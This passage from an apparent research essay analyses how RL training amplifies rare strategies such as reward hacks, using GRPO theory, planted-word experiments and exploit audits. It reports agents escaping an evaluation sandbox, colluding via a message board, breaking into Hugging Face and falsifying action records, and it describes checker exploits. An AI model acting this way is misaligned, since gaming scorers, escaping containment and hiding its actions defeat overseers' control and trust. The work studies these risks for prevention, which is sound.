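With p_ref = 0.1%, β = 5 and ε = 0.00001, the fixed point is about 0.9%, but the success rate never settles there. It goes from 0.1% to 35%, back to 0.15%, then up to 14%, because rare successes get a much larger advantage than common ones. With β = 0.1, even a success rate of one in a million rises above 99% in the first round.

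Mroueh used β = 0.1 to train a model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One pass through the training set raised the average success rate on test questions from 21% to 37.5%. This is far below the formula's prediction of near-certain success on almost any question the model could ever answer. Success rates on individual questions sometimes jumped or oscillated as the formula suggests, and rates initially measured at zero hardly changed. The theory, which leaves out clipping, seems to predict the direction of change correctly. It can't predict when a strategy will take over, because it replaces thousands of small, noisy gradient steps with exact solutions.

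### Which of several rewarded strategies wins

When an honest solution and a hack both pass the checker, they earn the same reward, so the ratio of their probabilities stays constant under the replicator equation. Mroueh's exact rounds also preserve this ratio because they multiply the probability of every successful output by the same factor. In both cases, if hacks make up 1% of successes before training, they still make up 1% after training.

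When two strategies both earn the maximum reward r*, softmax ascent favours the more common one. The log of their probability ratio changes at the rate (p_1 − p_2)(r* − r̄). Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the ratio grows in the strategy mixture they analyse, and Lochab and colleagues derive a similar result for GRPO.

Suppose the policy solves a task honestly in 30% of rollouts, hacks in 1% and fails in 69%. Under plain softmax ascent, the hack's log-probability at first rises at a rate of 0.09, while that of the honest solution rises at 0.29. Later, when the policy solves the task honestly in 80% of rollouts, hacks in 2% and fails in 18%, the hack's log-probability falls at a rate of 0.09, although every hack still earns full reward. A hack can therefore spread early in a run and then fade without any change to the checker.

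These changes are averages over possible samples. In a single update, correct solutions missing from the sampled group can lose probability even while the total probability of a correct answer rises. Plyusov and colleagues prove this for a softmax policy over separate outputs and identify two causes. When the probability-weighted reward of the sampled outputs is positive, the update lowers the score of every unsampled output, correct or not. Because probabilities must add up to 1, the sampled correct outputs also gain probability partly at the expense of the unsampled ones. If failures earn −1 and dominate the sample, the first effect reverses, so the reward that designers assign to failure can affect whether a rare strategy survives.

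Chance can also determine which strategy training amplifies. In a toy experiment by Lochab and colleagues with three correct outputs, the one with the highest initial probability eventually dominated. When all outputs started with equal probability, GRPO amplified whichever correct one happened to be sampled more often early on, which could not have been predicted by measuring the starting model.

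There is some evidence of the same pattern in real models. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) compared the probabilities of correct training samples before and after GRPO on 800 problems. Training usually raised the probability of samples that were likely relative to others in their group, and almost never raised that of the least likely ones. The paper ranked exact texts, though, so a low-ranked sample may have used a common method in unusual words. Plyusov and colleagues gave less weight to groups with many successes and found that a seven-billion-parameter model then solved 70.3% of mathematics problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 64.1% without the change. This suggests that standard GRPO had been suppressing rare solutions the model could still produce.

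All these results assume that strategies are separate options, in which case the most common of several equally rewarded strategies should win. Huang and colleagues drop this assumption in their collapse theorem. They derive a replicator-like equation in which the fitness of a rollout i is the average, over all training prompts and all rollouts j, of the coupling between i and j times the advantage of j. A rollout's fitness therefore rises with every rewarded rollout that pushes the parameters in a similar direction, including rollouts on other prompts. As a result, a generally useful strategy can start out rare and still beat one that is correct but specialised. This may be why hard-coding came to dominate in the experiments of Deng and colleagues although it was rare at first, since the same trick works on every puzzle where the model can see the tests.

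The theorem states that after an initial period, GRPO and two of its variants will, with high probability, have put nearly all the probability for a given prompt on one strategy. It rests on several assumptions:

- The training and test prompts come from the same distribution, and test accuracy stays strictly between 0 and 1 for the first 1/η steps, where η is the learning rate.
- Each step samples from the policy that the step before produced.
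- The learning rate is far below the clipping limit, rollouts are many tokens long, and 1/η is much larger than the rollout length but much smaller than its cube. A learning rate of one in a million and rollouts of 1,000 tokens would qualify.
- While strategies compete, the couplings, the advantages and the mix of rollouts within each strategy change slowly enough to count as constant. Huang and colleagues argue that this follows from the scale conditions.

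The proof also uses advantages that subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so it doesn't cover the boost that GRPO gives to lone successes. According to the theorem, concentration takes far fewer steps than a rollout has tokens. But the theorem doesn't quantify "far fewer", so forecasters can't use it to predict when concentration will begin. They also can't use it to identify the winning strategy unless the couplings can be measured. For a forecaster, the theorem is mainly a reason to expect one strategy to dominate each prompt, provided the assumptions hold.

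### Prime Intellect's planted words

Prime Intellect ran the most direct test of how a strategy's initial frequency affects its growth. Its May 2026 report describes 100-step runs with Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.0001. Each run had a hidden reward for one word. One run cost $0.64. The company used the same report to launch a programme of free runs on its training platform, so it has an interest in showing that small, cheap experiments are informative.

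The first experiment used the ancient-forest stories. The table compares its results with the time-to-half formulas for the replicator, GRPO with very large groups, and plain softmax ascent. The formulas don't specify how many steps are in a time unit, so each column is scaled to match the 11 steps for "forgotten".

| Word | Initial frequency | Steps to half | Replicator | Large-group GRPO | Plain softmax |
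|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 | – | – | – |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 | 27 | 47 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 24 | 51 | 147 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 26 | 62 | 218 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 | 29 | 88 | 431 |

"Tuesday" was so close to half at step 100 that it would probably have reached it soon afterwards. The replicator formula works for "midnight" but predicts far too fast a rise for the three rarest words, and plain softmax predicts far too slow a rise. The square-root law of large-group GRPO comes closest overall, with errors of up to about 50%.

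In Prime Intellect's data, halving the initial frequency adds more steps as the frequency falls. Each halving adds about 3 steps from "forgotten" to "midnight" and about 15 from "midnight" to "ocean", and the single halving from "copper" to "Tuesday" adds more than 55. Prime Intellect describes the curve differently, reporting that each doubling of the initial frequency saves three to five steps above 1% and that the curve flattens below 1%.

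The report attributes the slow start of rare words to an early search phase. If the batch size counts rollouts and the measured frequency is right, the first "Tuesday" should appear after about five steps on average. Most of the delay would then come from slow amplification after discovery, as the softmax and GRPO formulas predict.

The lowest frequencies are also uncertain. All six reported frequencies are multiples of 1/640, so those for "Tuesday", "copper" and "ocean" may be based on one, two and three occurrences. One occurrence in 640 is compatible with a true frequency anywhere from about 1 in 25,000 to 1 in 115, so we can't be sure which of the three words was rarest. With one reported time per word, the table can provide evidence against the replicator formula for rare words but can't establish the square-root law.

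The words also differ in how well they fit a forest story. Rewarding "copper" changed little else, since a story can easily include a copper key. Rewarding "Tuesday" moved the model from fairy tales towards adventure stories and changed the frequency of nine other tracked words by more than five percentage points, including a 20-point rise in "iron". If "Tuesday" required a different kind of story, that requirement, rather than the word's frequency, may explain some of its delay.

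Prime Intellect concludes from these runs that no level of rarity is safe and that rarity only delays a hack. But the experiment tested no word rarer than about 1 in 640, and the formulas give very different predictions below that. For a word that starts at 1 in 100,000, the replicator formula as scaled in the table gives about 50 steps. Extrapolating from "Tuesday" gives about 1,250 steps under the square-root law and more than 15,000 if time grows as 1/p_0, as it should once a word is far too rare to appear in most groups. In a run of a few hundred steps, the word would therefore take over under the replicator formula but not under the other two.

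The second experiment varied the visible task. The model wrote short texts under explicit rules, such as using no commas or writing exactly five sentences. The total reward was a weighted average of the rule-following score and the hidden reward for the word "silver".

| Visible task | Visible score during training | Steps until half the responses contain "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Pass every check | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
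| Easiest check only | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Pass any one check | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| All checks, averaged | Rises from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Seven checks, averaged | Rises from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

"Silver" spread fastest when the visible task was unreachable or already solved, and more slowly when the model could still improve at it. Prime Intellect explains this as competition for a limited budget of gradient signal. GRPO's normalisation would supply a specific mechanism, if the runs used it. Let w be the weight of the hidden reward, p the share of responses with the word and v the variance of the visible score within a group. If the two rewards are independent, using the word raises the advantage by

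w/√(w²·p(1 − p) + (1 − w)²·v)

When every response has the same visible score, the weight on the hidden reward cancels, and the word that earns that reward gets the full boost for rarity. If the two rewards have equal weights and the word appears in 1% of responses, the gap in advantage between responses with and without the word is 10. The gap falls to 4.5 when the visible score has a standard deviation of 0.2. If training didn't divide by the standard deviation of the total reward, the visible score would not change the hidden reward's average effect on the update, and any competition between the two rewards would have to come from elsewhere, such as shared parameters.

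The protection was limited, since "silver" reached half of responses in all five configurations. The order in which the hack spread doesn't entirely fit the explanation, because it spread sooner with all checks than with seven, even though the visible score rose more with all checks (0.28 versus 0.18). Each configuration has only one figure, so chance may account for some of the differences.

Prime Intellect found that the hack spread more readily when it added a conflicting rule, which banned the letter "v" and therefore the word "silver". It suggests that the rule made the visible task harder, so the visible score levelled off and the hidden reward became the only way to improve. The rule was also a weak deterrent. If a prompt averages ten checks, breaking one lowers the reward by (1 − w)/10, while using the word adds w, so the hack raises the total reward whenever w is above 1/11.

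Instructions in the prompt had mixed effects. With no system message, the one-billion-parameter model first used "silver" in more than half of its responses at step 64. This happened at step 41 when the model was told not to write about metals or metallic colours, and at step 51 when it was told that it could optimise for any scoring pattern. In a three-billion-parameter model, the ban on metals again sped up the hack, from step 66 to step 53, but with the permissive message the hack did not take off within 100 steps. Prime Intellect suspects that mentioning metals makes "silver" more likely, even when the instruction is to avoid them. If so, the ban raised p_0, and counting how often "silver" appears under each prompt before training would test this.

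The company also reports that the variance of the hidden reward within groups peaked within two steps of when "silver" passed half of responses, and treats this as the mechanism by which the word took over. A yes-or-no reward has variance p(1 − p), which is always greatest at p = 1/2, so the peak would coincide with that moment whatever caused the word to spread. In these runs, "silver" went from near zero to half of responses in roughly 20 steps.

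## What changes when episodes are long

A model can carry out Prime Intellect's planted-word hack by writing a single word, but an agent that cheats over fifty turns has to get many steps right in sequence. The probability of the whole strategy is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so long strategies start out very rare, and anything else the model learns can greatly change their probability.

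### How the chances multiply

Suppose a strategy needs 20 choices, and the policy makes each one correctly with probability 0.5. The strategy's initial probability is p = 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million, so a run with 256 rollouts per step would take about 4,100 steps on average to produce a first success. Now suppose that training on other tasks raises the chance at each choice to 0.7 before any rollout has earned reward for this strategy. Then p = 0.7²⁰ ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁴, which is about 800 times higher, and the first success takes about five steps on average.

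The initial policy can therefore be a poor guide to what a run will find later. A forecaster could sample the starting model 100,000 times, never see a strategy, and correctly conclude that it is rare, but that conclusion could be wrong a few hundred steps into training. Measurement errors also multiply across choices. If the true chance at each choice is 1.1 times the forecaster's estimate, the estimate of p is too low by a factor of about 7 for a strategy of 20 choices and about 14,000 for one of 100.

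The multiplication is exact only if each factor is the chance of a choice given all the earlier ones, and these chances can differ widely. An agent might look for the hidden tests in one episode in 1,000, then follow through with probability 0.9 at each of 19 further choices. Then p is about 1 in 7,400, mostly because the first choice is so rare. Raising 0.9 to 0.95 would multiply p by only about 2.8. A forecaster who can divide a strategy into parts should find out which parts are rare. The common parts are easy to measure, and their improvement during training may be fairly easy to predict.

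### Fewer episodes, more attempts in each

Long episodes use more tokens, so a run with a fixed number of tokens can include fewer of them. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment (Zhang, 2026), an answer to a school mathematics problem takes about 500 tokens. Agents repairing real software averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens in one set-up that the survey cites. A billion tokens is therefore enough for two million of the short answers or about 7,600 of the long episodes. A behaviour that occurs once in 700,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in the short answers. To have the same chance of appearing in the long episodes, a behaviour would have to occur about once in 2,500 attempts.

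Large runs can still collect many episodes. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) trained agents on AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps, with 32 attempts at each of 90 tasks per update, or 2,880 episodes. At that rate, a strategy that occurs once in a million episodes would take about 350 updates to appear.

Search within an episode has the opposite effect. If an agent can see that a step has failed and undo it, it can try again. If each try succeeds half the time and the agent gets up to three tries per choice, its chance of getting past a choice is 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. The chance of completing all 20 choices then rises from one in a million to 7%. The episode less than doubles in length, because the agent needs fewer than two tries per choice on average.

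| Choices needed | Chance of 0.5 at each | Chance of 0.7 at each | Chance of 0.5, up to three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 17% | 51% |
| 20 | 1 in 1,050,000 | 1 in 1,250 | 7% |
| 50 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 56 million | 1 in 790 |

The last column assumes that the tries are independent, which is optimistic because an agent that misunderstands a problem tends to repeat its mistake. Even so, a forecaster who samples the starting model with a small token limit and then trains it with a large one will probably underestimate what the model can find.

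Partial credit and easier tasks also help, because the policy no longer has to complete the whole strategy by luck. Suppose an easier task needs only five of the 20 choices. The policy succeeds at it in 3% of rollouts, so training can soon raise the probability of each of those five choices to, say, 0.95. The probability of the full strategy then rises from one in a million to about 1 in 42,000. Hacks can benefit in the same way, even though designers don't knowingly give partial credit for them. Many of the steps in a long hack are ordinary skills, such as finding files, reading error messages and persisting after a failure, and training on honest tasks reinforces those skills all the time.

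### Which actions get the credit

*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out how much each action contributed to a single score for the whole episode. Zhang points out that because GRPO uses one advantage for a whole rollout, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

Suppose an agent starts an episode with a 3% chance of success. Halfway through, it finds a file that raises the chance by 92 percentage points to 95%, and its later actions add the remaining 5 points when it succeeds. GRPO compares the final result with the average result of episodes that have the same starting point, so it gives every action an advantage of 0.97 before dividing by the standard deviation. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) criticises this fixed baseline for ignoring how the agent's chance of success changes during the episode.

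Such crude credit can strengthen useless actions in successful episodes and weaken useful ones in failed episodes, as *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) describes. In an online-shopping task from *AdaStep* (2026), two agents choose the right product and options. One buys it and finishes in 8 steps, while the other goes back to the search results, browses more pages and finishes in 23. If both episodes get the same reward, training strengthens the detour along with the purchase. Training can also strengthen wrong tool calls, because an agent that makes them but still gives the right answer is rewarded for the whole episode, as *Tracking the Moving Frontier* (2026) notes.

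Training penalizes useful actions when they occur in failed attempts, and most attempts at a hard task fail. *HPO* (2026) calculates how often a rollout gets a positive or negative advantage when the reward is 0 or 1. If the policy succeeds 5% of the time and groups contain 16 rollouts, 5% of rollouts have a positive advantage and 51% a negative one. The other 44% have zero advantage because every rollout in their group failed.

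A habit that has no effect on success, such as listing the same directory twice, gains nothing from this on average. Suppose 10% of episodes contain the habit, and one episode in a group of 32 succeeds. The success gets an advantage of √31 ≈ 5.6, and each failure gets about −0.18. If the successful episode contains the habit, the advantages of all episodes with the habit add up to about +5.0. If it doesn't, they add up to about −0.56. The first case has a 10% chance and the second 90%, so the expected total is zero.

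When a run depends on a few rare successes, incidental behaviour doesn't average out. Training strongly reinforces whatever the agent happened to do in the first success, and another seed would favour different habits. These habits are almost impossible to predict before training. A habit that consistently accompanies success without causing it is easier to predict, because averaging doesn't remove its advantage. For example, if agents that explore more also succeed more often, training will strengthen the other things those agents tend to do.

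Researchers have measured misplaced credit in individual cases. *AdaStep* examined GiGPO, a method that adds a comparison between actions taken from the same state. In a simulated household task that required cooling, four agents took the useless step of washing a pot, and one of them later succeeded. GiGPO gave the washing an advantage of +4.13 in that episode and −0.74 in each of the other three, for a total of +1.91. *SALT* (2025) gives a case with the opposite sign, in which walking to a countertop received −1.854 because the episode failed. After averaging over other episodes that contained the same step, some of them successful, the figure was 0.138. These examples show the size of the errors, but not how often they become lasting habits.

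Some evidence from models that write long reasoning before an answer suggests lasting effects. *Reasoning models sometimes output illegible chains of thought* reports that the R1 models, which DeepSeek made from DeepSeek-V3 with reinforcement learning, sometimes write illegible text, mostly late in their reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 almost never does. Training may have strengthened text that happened to accompany correct answers, or it may simply have been unstable. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure of how much the reasoning affects the final answer, and concludes that rewarding answers doesn't guarantee that the reasoning matters.

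*Explore More, Drift Less* argues that a single score per episode can be enough even on long tasks, if training samples widely and limits drift. Training learns only from groups of episodes that mix successes and failures, and larger groups help because fewer of these mixed groups have just one success. With a 5% success rate, 83% of mixed groups of 8 have exactly one success, compared with 40% of mixed groups of 32. Comparing individual steps gives noisy estimates, since few episodes pass through the same state. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore combines episode-level and step-level credit, in proportions that depend on how unlikely each response was. Zhang counts 56 credit-assignment methods published between January 2024 and July 2026. A forecaster needs to know which one a run uses, because two methods can strengthen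 different parts of the same successful episode.

### The effective horizon

Reinforcement learning would hardly ever solve long tasks if it had to find long strategies by luck alone. With A actions per step and T steps, there are A^T possible action sequences, and in the worst case an algorithm has to try about half of them. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, asked why algorithms that explore at random often succeed anyway.

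Their answer starts from a simple procedure called Greedy Over Random Policy, or GORP. From the current state, GORP tries every sequence of k actions, finishes each one m times by acting at random, and averages the total reward. It keeps the first action of the best sequence and repeats the process from the next state. Over a whole episode this takes T²·A^k·m time steps, which can also be written as T²·A^H with H = k + log_A m. Let m_k be the smallest m with which GORP finds an optimal policy at least half the time. The *effective horizon* is

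H = min over k of (k + log_A m_k)

It replaces the full length T in the exponent, so a long task can be easy if H is small.

The strategy in the earlier example consists of 20 choices with two options each. If only the complete strategy earns reward, both options for the first choice earn almost zero on average. Even after the right first choice, only one random continuation in 524,288 succeeds, and H is close to 20. But if the final score is the number of right choices, the right first option leads to an average score of 10.5 and the wrong one to 9.5. The standard deviation is about 2.2, so 50 random continuations of each option are enough to pick the better one about 99% of the time, even if the agent sees no score until the end. A long task is hard when partly correct attempts score no better than completely wrong ones, and delaying the reward doesn't by itself cause this.

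Laidlaw and colleagues tested the measure on BRIDGE, a collection of 155 environments from Atari and Procgen games and MiniGrid gridworlds. All are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. The researchers listed every state in each environment, which let them calculate bounds on H exactly. They then trained two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN, for five million time steps and compared the results with several predictions. The correlations below are rank correlations with the number of time steps each algorithm needed.

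| Basis of prediction | Correlation for PPO | Correlation for DQN | Accuracy on whether PPO succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case formula | 0.24 | 0.15 | 63% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 86% |
| Results of the other algorithm | 0.77 | 0.77 | 85% |

PPO solved 95 of the 155 environments, so always predicting success would have been right 61% of the time. The 86% figure also comes from the cut-off that best fitted the results. Still, a quantity calculated from the environment predicted PPO's results about as well as running DQN did. In absolute terms the predictions were less accurate, typically off by a factor of 31 for PPO and 67 for DQN.

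The measure was worse at predicting the effect of changing the reward. When the researchers added intermediate rewards to the gridworlds, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in training time was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. This result is more relevant to predicting the effect of partial credit on a hack.

In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) extended the theory to environments with chance events. They modified the 155 environments so that the previous action had a 25% chance of repeating at each step. Their procedure, SQIRL, explores at random and uses a neural network to estimate which actions lead to high reward. It solved 69 of the environments, compared with 96 for PPO and 76 for DQN, and solved none that both PPO and DQN failed to solve. Its training times had a correlation of 0.83 with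 PPO's. This test compares one algorithm's performance with another's, so it supports the theory less directly than a test that calculates H in advance.

Both papers run their tests in games and gridworlds, and the method doesn't transfer easily to language-model agents, because nobody can list every state of a computer with a file system and a network connection. Language models also depend heavily on generalisation, applying what worked in one situation to another, and the measure doesn't account for this. It predicts whether training will find an optimal policy, but not which one training will find when an honest solution and a hack earn the same reward.

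A rough version for language models seems feasible, though. The definition allows a pretrained policy in place of random actions, and Laidlaw and colleagues tried this in 82 environments. A forecaster could save an episode partway through, try several next actions, have the starting model finish the episode many times after each one, and check whether steps towards a known hack raise the average score. If they do, the model can learn the hack piece by piece. Otherwise, training can't reinforce the hack until the model completes it in some episode.

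### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. Agents escaped their isolated test environment and, between July 11 and 13, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research investigated on OpenAI's premises. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

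The intrusion happened during evaluation, but according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the behaviours involved had developed in training. In May, agents in training runs were given tasks that depended on files they couldn't reach. Some looked for ways round the restrictions and left notes on a shared internal service, which other agents found and answered. OpenAI believes the models were generalising from training with an official collaboration tool, where they had learned that working with other agents was useful. Improvised communication was rare at first, but training then reinforced it. In one of the runs behind the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat, while more serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems also became more common, and some of them had earned reward.

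This account fits the compounding argument well. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and collaborative. Both traits are useful in honest work, and together they made a long and previously improbable strategy much more likely. However, the evidence for this account comes from OpenAI's own review of past reasoning and actions, and the independent investigation did not cover the training runs.

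The incident is also the clearest evidence of search within an episode. No model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and some of these were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198, so the agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one. They were also more likely to use the board when they were allowed more reasoning. An agent with an impossible task can't finish early, so if it has plenty of time, it goes on trying other things.

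Rollouts are not independent when agents can communicate. Suppose a trick occurs to one agent in 1,000. If 1,200 agents work separately, each has a 0.1% chance of finding it. If they share discoveries, each has a 70% chance of being able to use it, because only one of them needs to find it. Wijk and colleagues report that the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone, often because some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. Sampling single agents before the evaluation would not have revealed this.

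OpenAI describes an attempt to find or steal solutions, whereas Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task. But they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer, so they didn't rely on this method. As far as the investigators could tell, no such check existed. If so, even someone who understood the real scoring rule perfectly would have predicted a much simpler hack, because the agents' strategy depended on a mistaken belief about that rule.

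OpenAI had foreseen some of the contributing factors. It knew that models cheat on tests and had built the isolated environment partly to prevent unauthorised network activity. The benchmark's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible. But OpenAI calls the coordination between agents unexpected. When staff traced suspicious activity to the agents in late June, they decided not to stop the evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as missed warnings. By the time staff made that decision, the agents had already communicated and reached the internet without permission, so predicting that they would do so again didn't require a theory of training.

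The scale and purpose of the attack were harder to foresee. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) lists the wrong assumptions she held when she joined the investigation. She thought that a few agents had broken out separately, or that one agent had spawned several others, and that they wanted the answer keys. She didn't expect agents to sacrifice their own results for the group, or to put great effort into falsifying records of their actions. She made these mistakes even though she studies such behaviour professionally and OpenAI had already disclosed the attack.

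## Listing the available exploits before training

A forecaster can estimate the probability of an exploit only after someone has described it. These descriptions can come from reading the scoring code, asking a model to look for loopholes, or sampling the untrained policy and categorizing its behavior.

### Reading, asking and sampling

Reading the scoring code works best when an ordinary program gives the reward. Suppose a checker passes a list of numbers to the submitted code, which should return the largest, and then computes the right answer from the same list. A submission can overwrite every number with 0 and return 0. The checker then finds that the largest number is 0 and accepts the answer. A careful reader can spot this exploit without running any model. Reading helps much less when the scorer is a language model, because the code doesn't show that the model will accept a lone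 "{" as a correct answer.

Someone still has to confirm that a suspected exploit works. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) does this by running exploits against programming tasks. It cites an earlier audit in which AI agents attacked, repaired and solved 1,968 command-line tasks and found 323 (16%) hackable. That audit relied on a language model to confirm the hacks, with a manual check of 49 environments. Language model judges can be unreliable, and in another study the paper cites, one detected malicious software repairs with only 55.4% accuracy.

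When a forecaster asks a model to search for exploits, the wording of the prompt affects the results. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses a series of prompts that range from permissive to strict. The most permissive asks the model to hack whenever it can, to help test the environments. Another tells it that passing the grading script is the only goal. A neutral version describes the hacks as behaviour that models have shown during reinforcement learning, and the two strictest call them undesirable. Comparing results across the series shows how far a model's hacking depends on permission. But a prompt that describes the hacks is a poor test of whether the model could have thought of them itself.

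Sampling the untrained policy doesn't require such a prompt. Deng and colleagues drew 1,024 rollouts per problem for the puzzles with the `run_tests()` loophole and 256 per problem for those with visible examples. Drawing 1,024 rollouts for each of 992 problems produces about a million rollouts. A program can count known hacks in a sample of that size, but people or another model have to look for new ones. They could start with the rollouts labelled "other" that earned full reward.

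### EleutherAI's 26 exploit types

To measure how much a search misses, researchers need tasks whose exploits they already know. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI, describes a collection of about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own exploitable checker, and there is a secure checker for comparison. The easiest exploit is to insert a particular string as a comment. One of the hardest is to alter the inputs from which the checker computes the expected answers, as in the example with the list of numbers. Every problem description also contains a hint that makes it possible to deduce the exploit, disguised as a specification, log or error message, but real training environments may not include such hints.

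A submission that passes the exploitable checker but fails the secure one may be a hack, or it may be a genuine attempt with a bug that the exploitable checker doesn't catch. In one training run that EleutherAI presents, many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts with such bugs.

EleutherAI first tried reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. It varied the settings and the mix of exploits, and in some runs gave the model feedback and a second attempt. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. A forecaster with a full list of the working exploits would have been wrong to expect them to become common in these runs.

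The researchers then fine-tuned four models on 371 examples covering 13 of the exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without the request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in less than 5%.

### Being able to find an exploit and tending to use it

GPT-OSS and Qwen were about equally able to find exploits, but GPT-OSS used them at least five times as often as Qwen when not asked to. A prompted search can list only the exploits a model is able to find, and the initial probability of each one also depends on how often the model tries it unprompted. No fixed factor converts the prompted rate into the unprompted rate, because asking for exploits multiplied the rate by about 1.4 for GPT-OSS and by more than 7 for Qwen.

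EleutherAI suspects that Qwen learned so slowly in reinforcement learning because it had only a weak tendency to hack. The report contains no reinforcement learning results for GPT-OSS, so this remains a guess. The UK replication with open models is evidence against it, since its GPT-OSS models did not learn to hack unless the prompt described the hacks. EleutherAI used worked examples instead of documents, which may explain the difference. A model family's tendency to hack in one experiment is weak evidence about its tendency in another.

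Reinforcement learning can also change how often a model uses the exploits it can find. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero the same tool-use tasks, and R1-Zero, which had gone through reinforcement learning, hacked substantially more often. The list should therefore include exploits that a model can find but almost never uses, even if their initial probability is too small to measure by counting. EleutherAI's later work on importance sampling tries to estimate such probabilities.

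How much repeated attempts would improve on a 35% success rate depends on why the other attempts failed. If every attempt had an independent 35% chance of finding each exploit, five attempts would find 88% of them. If the model always found the same 35% of exploits and never the rest, more attempts would add nothing. The truth is probably somewhere in between. Fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked, but Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B showed some ability to find one type, "mock functionality replacement", only after fine-tuning.

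### Loopholes in simulated institutions

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, directly compared searches by a frozen model with reinforcement learning. They built 72 simulated institutions. For 32 of them, they took real regulations that authorities had later amended to close loopholes, and removed the amendments. Another 20 contained planted loopholes, and the last 20 moved the same planted loopholes to invented worlds.

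The policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, received the rules and the scoring scheme and wrote a plan in plain language. A second model translated the plan into actions, simulated the outcome and scored it. Whenever a loophole worked, the system added a rule against it to the next prompt, so the policy had to find a different one. No prompt told the policy to look for loopholes. The table shows the share of known loopholes that each method found with the same number of rollouts.

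| Method | Real regulations | Planted loopholes | Invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling the frozen model in one pass | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Prompting it repeatedly with the growing list of bans | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolving plans by mutation and recombination | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

Liu and colleagues emphasise the first column, where reinforcement learning found the most, and argue that updating the parameters lets the search find weaknesses that a frozen model cannot. But reinforcement learning led one-pass sampling by 7.5 percentage points there and trailed it by 8.5 points in the invented worlds. These results are fairly encouraging for a forecaster, because even where training found more loopholes, plain sampling found over half as many. However, plain sampling used as many rollouts as the training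 run, and the averages don't show whether the two methods found the same loopholes.

These figures depend on a language model that decided whether a plan matched a known loophole. It agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 test pairs, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may count too many matches for broad plans. One plan for buying cheap airline tickets matched nine of the ten amendments in its environment.

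In the experiment, models often refused when asked directly about loopholes, but almost never when asked for a plan that would score well, even though the resulting plans used loopholes. Asking the policy to review its own plans was a poor way to identify those that used loopholes, since it flagged only 37% of the loopholes that reinforcement learning had found.

Even a carefully researched list was incomplete. On the real regulations, 12.8% of the distinct strategies that reinforcement learning found matched no known amendment, although some of these may not be workable loopholes. When Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 rounds to 100, the best scores came early in most of the five environments, but new loopholes kept appearing until the end.

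### What average scores miss in the gridworlds

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converts the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid-based games, into text for language models. Each game has an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designers want. In Boat Race, the agent is meant to complete laps of a track, and it earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. It can exploit this by stepping back and forth over one arrow.

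The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters using GRPO, in groups of four rollouts. Before training, all the models scored near the minimum, and there was no gap between observed and hidden reward of the kind that appeared later. In Boat Race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models then reached an observed reward of about 22 with a hidden reward near zero, against a possible hidden reward of around 50. (The 14-billion-parameter run stopped before it had fully converged.)

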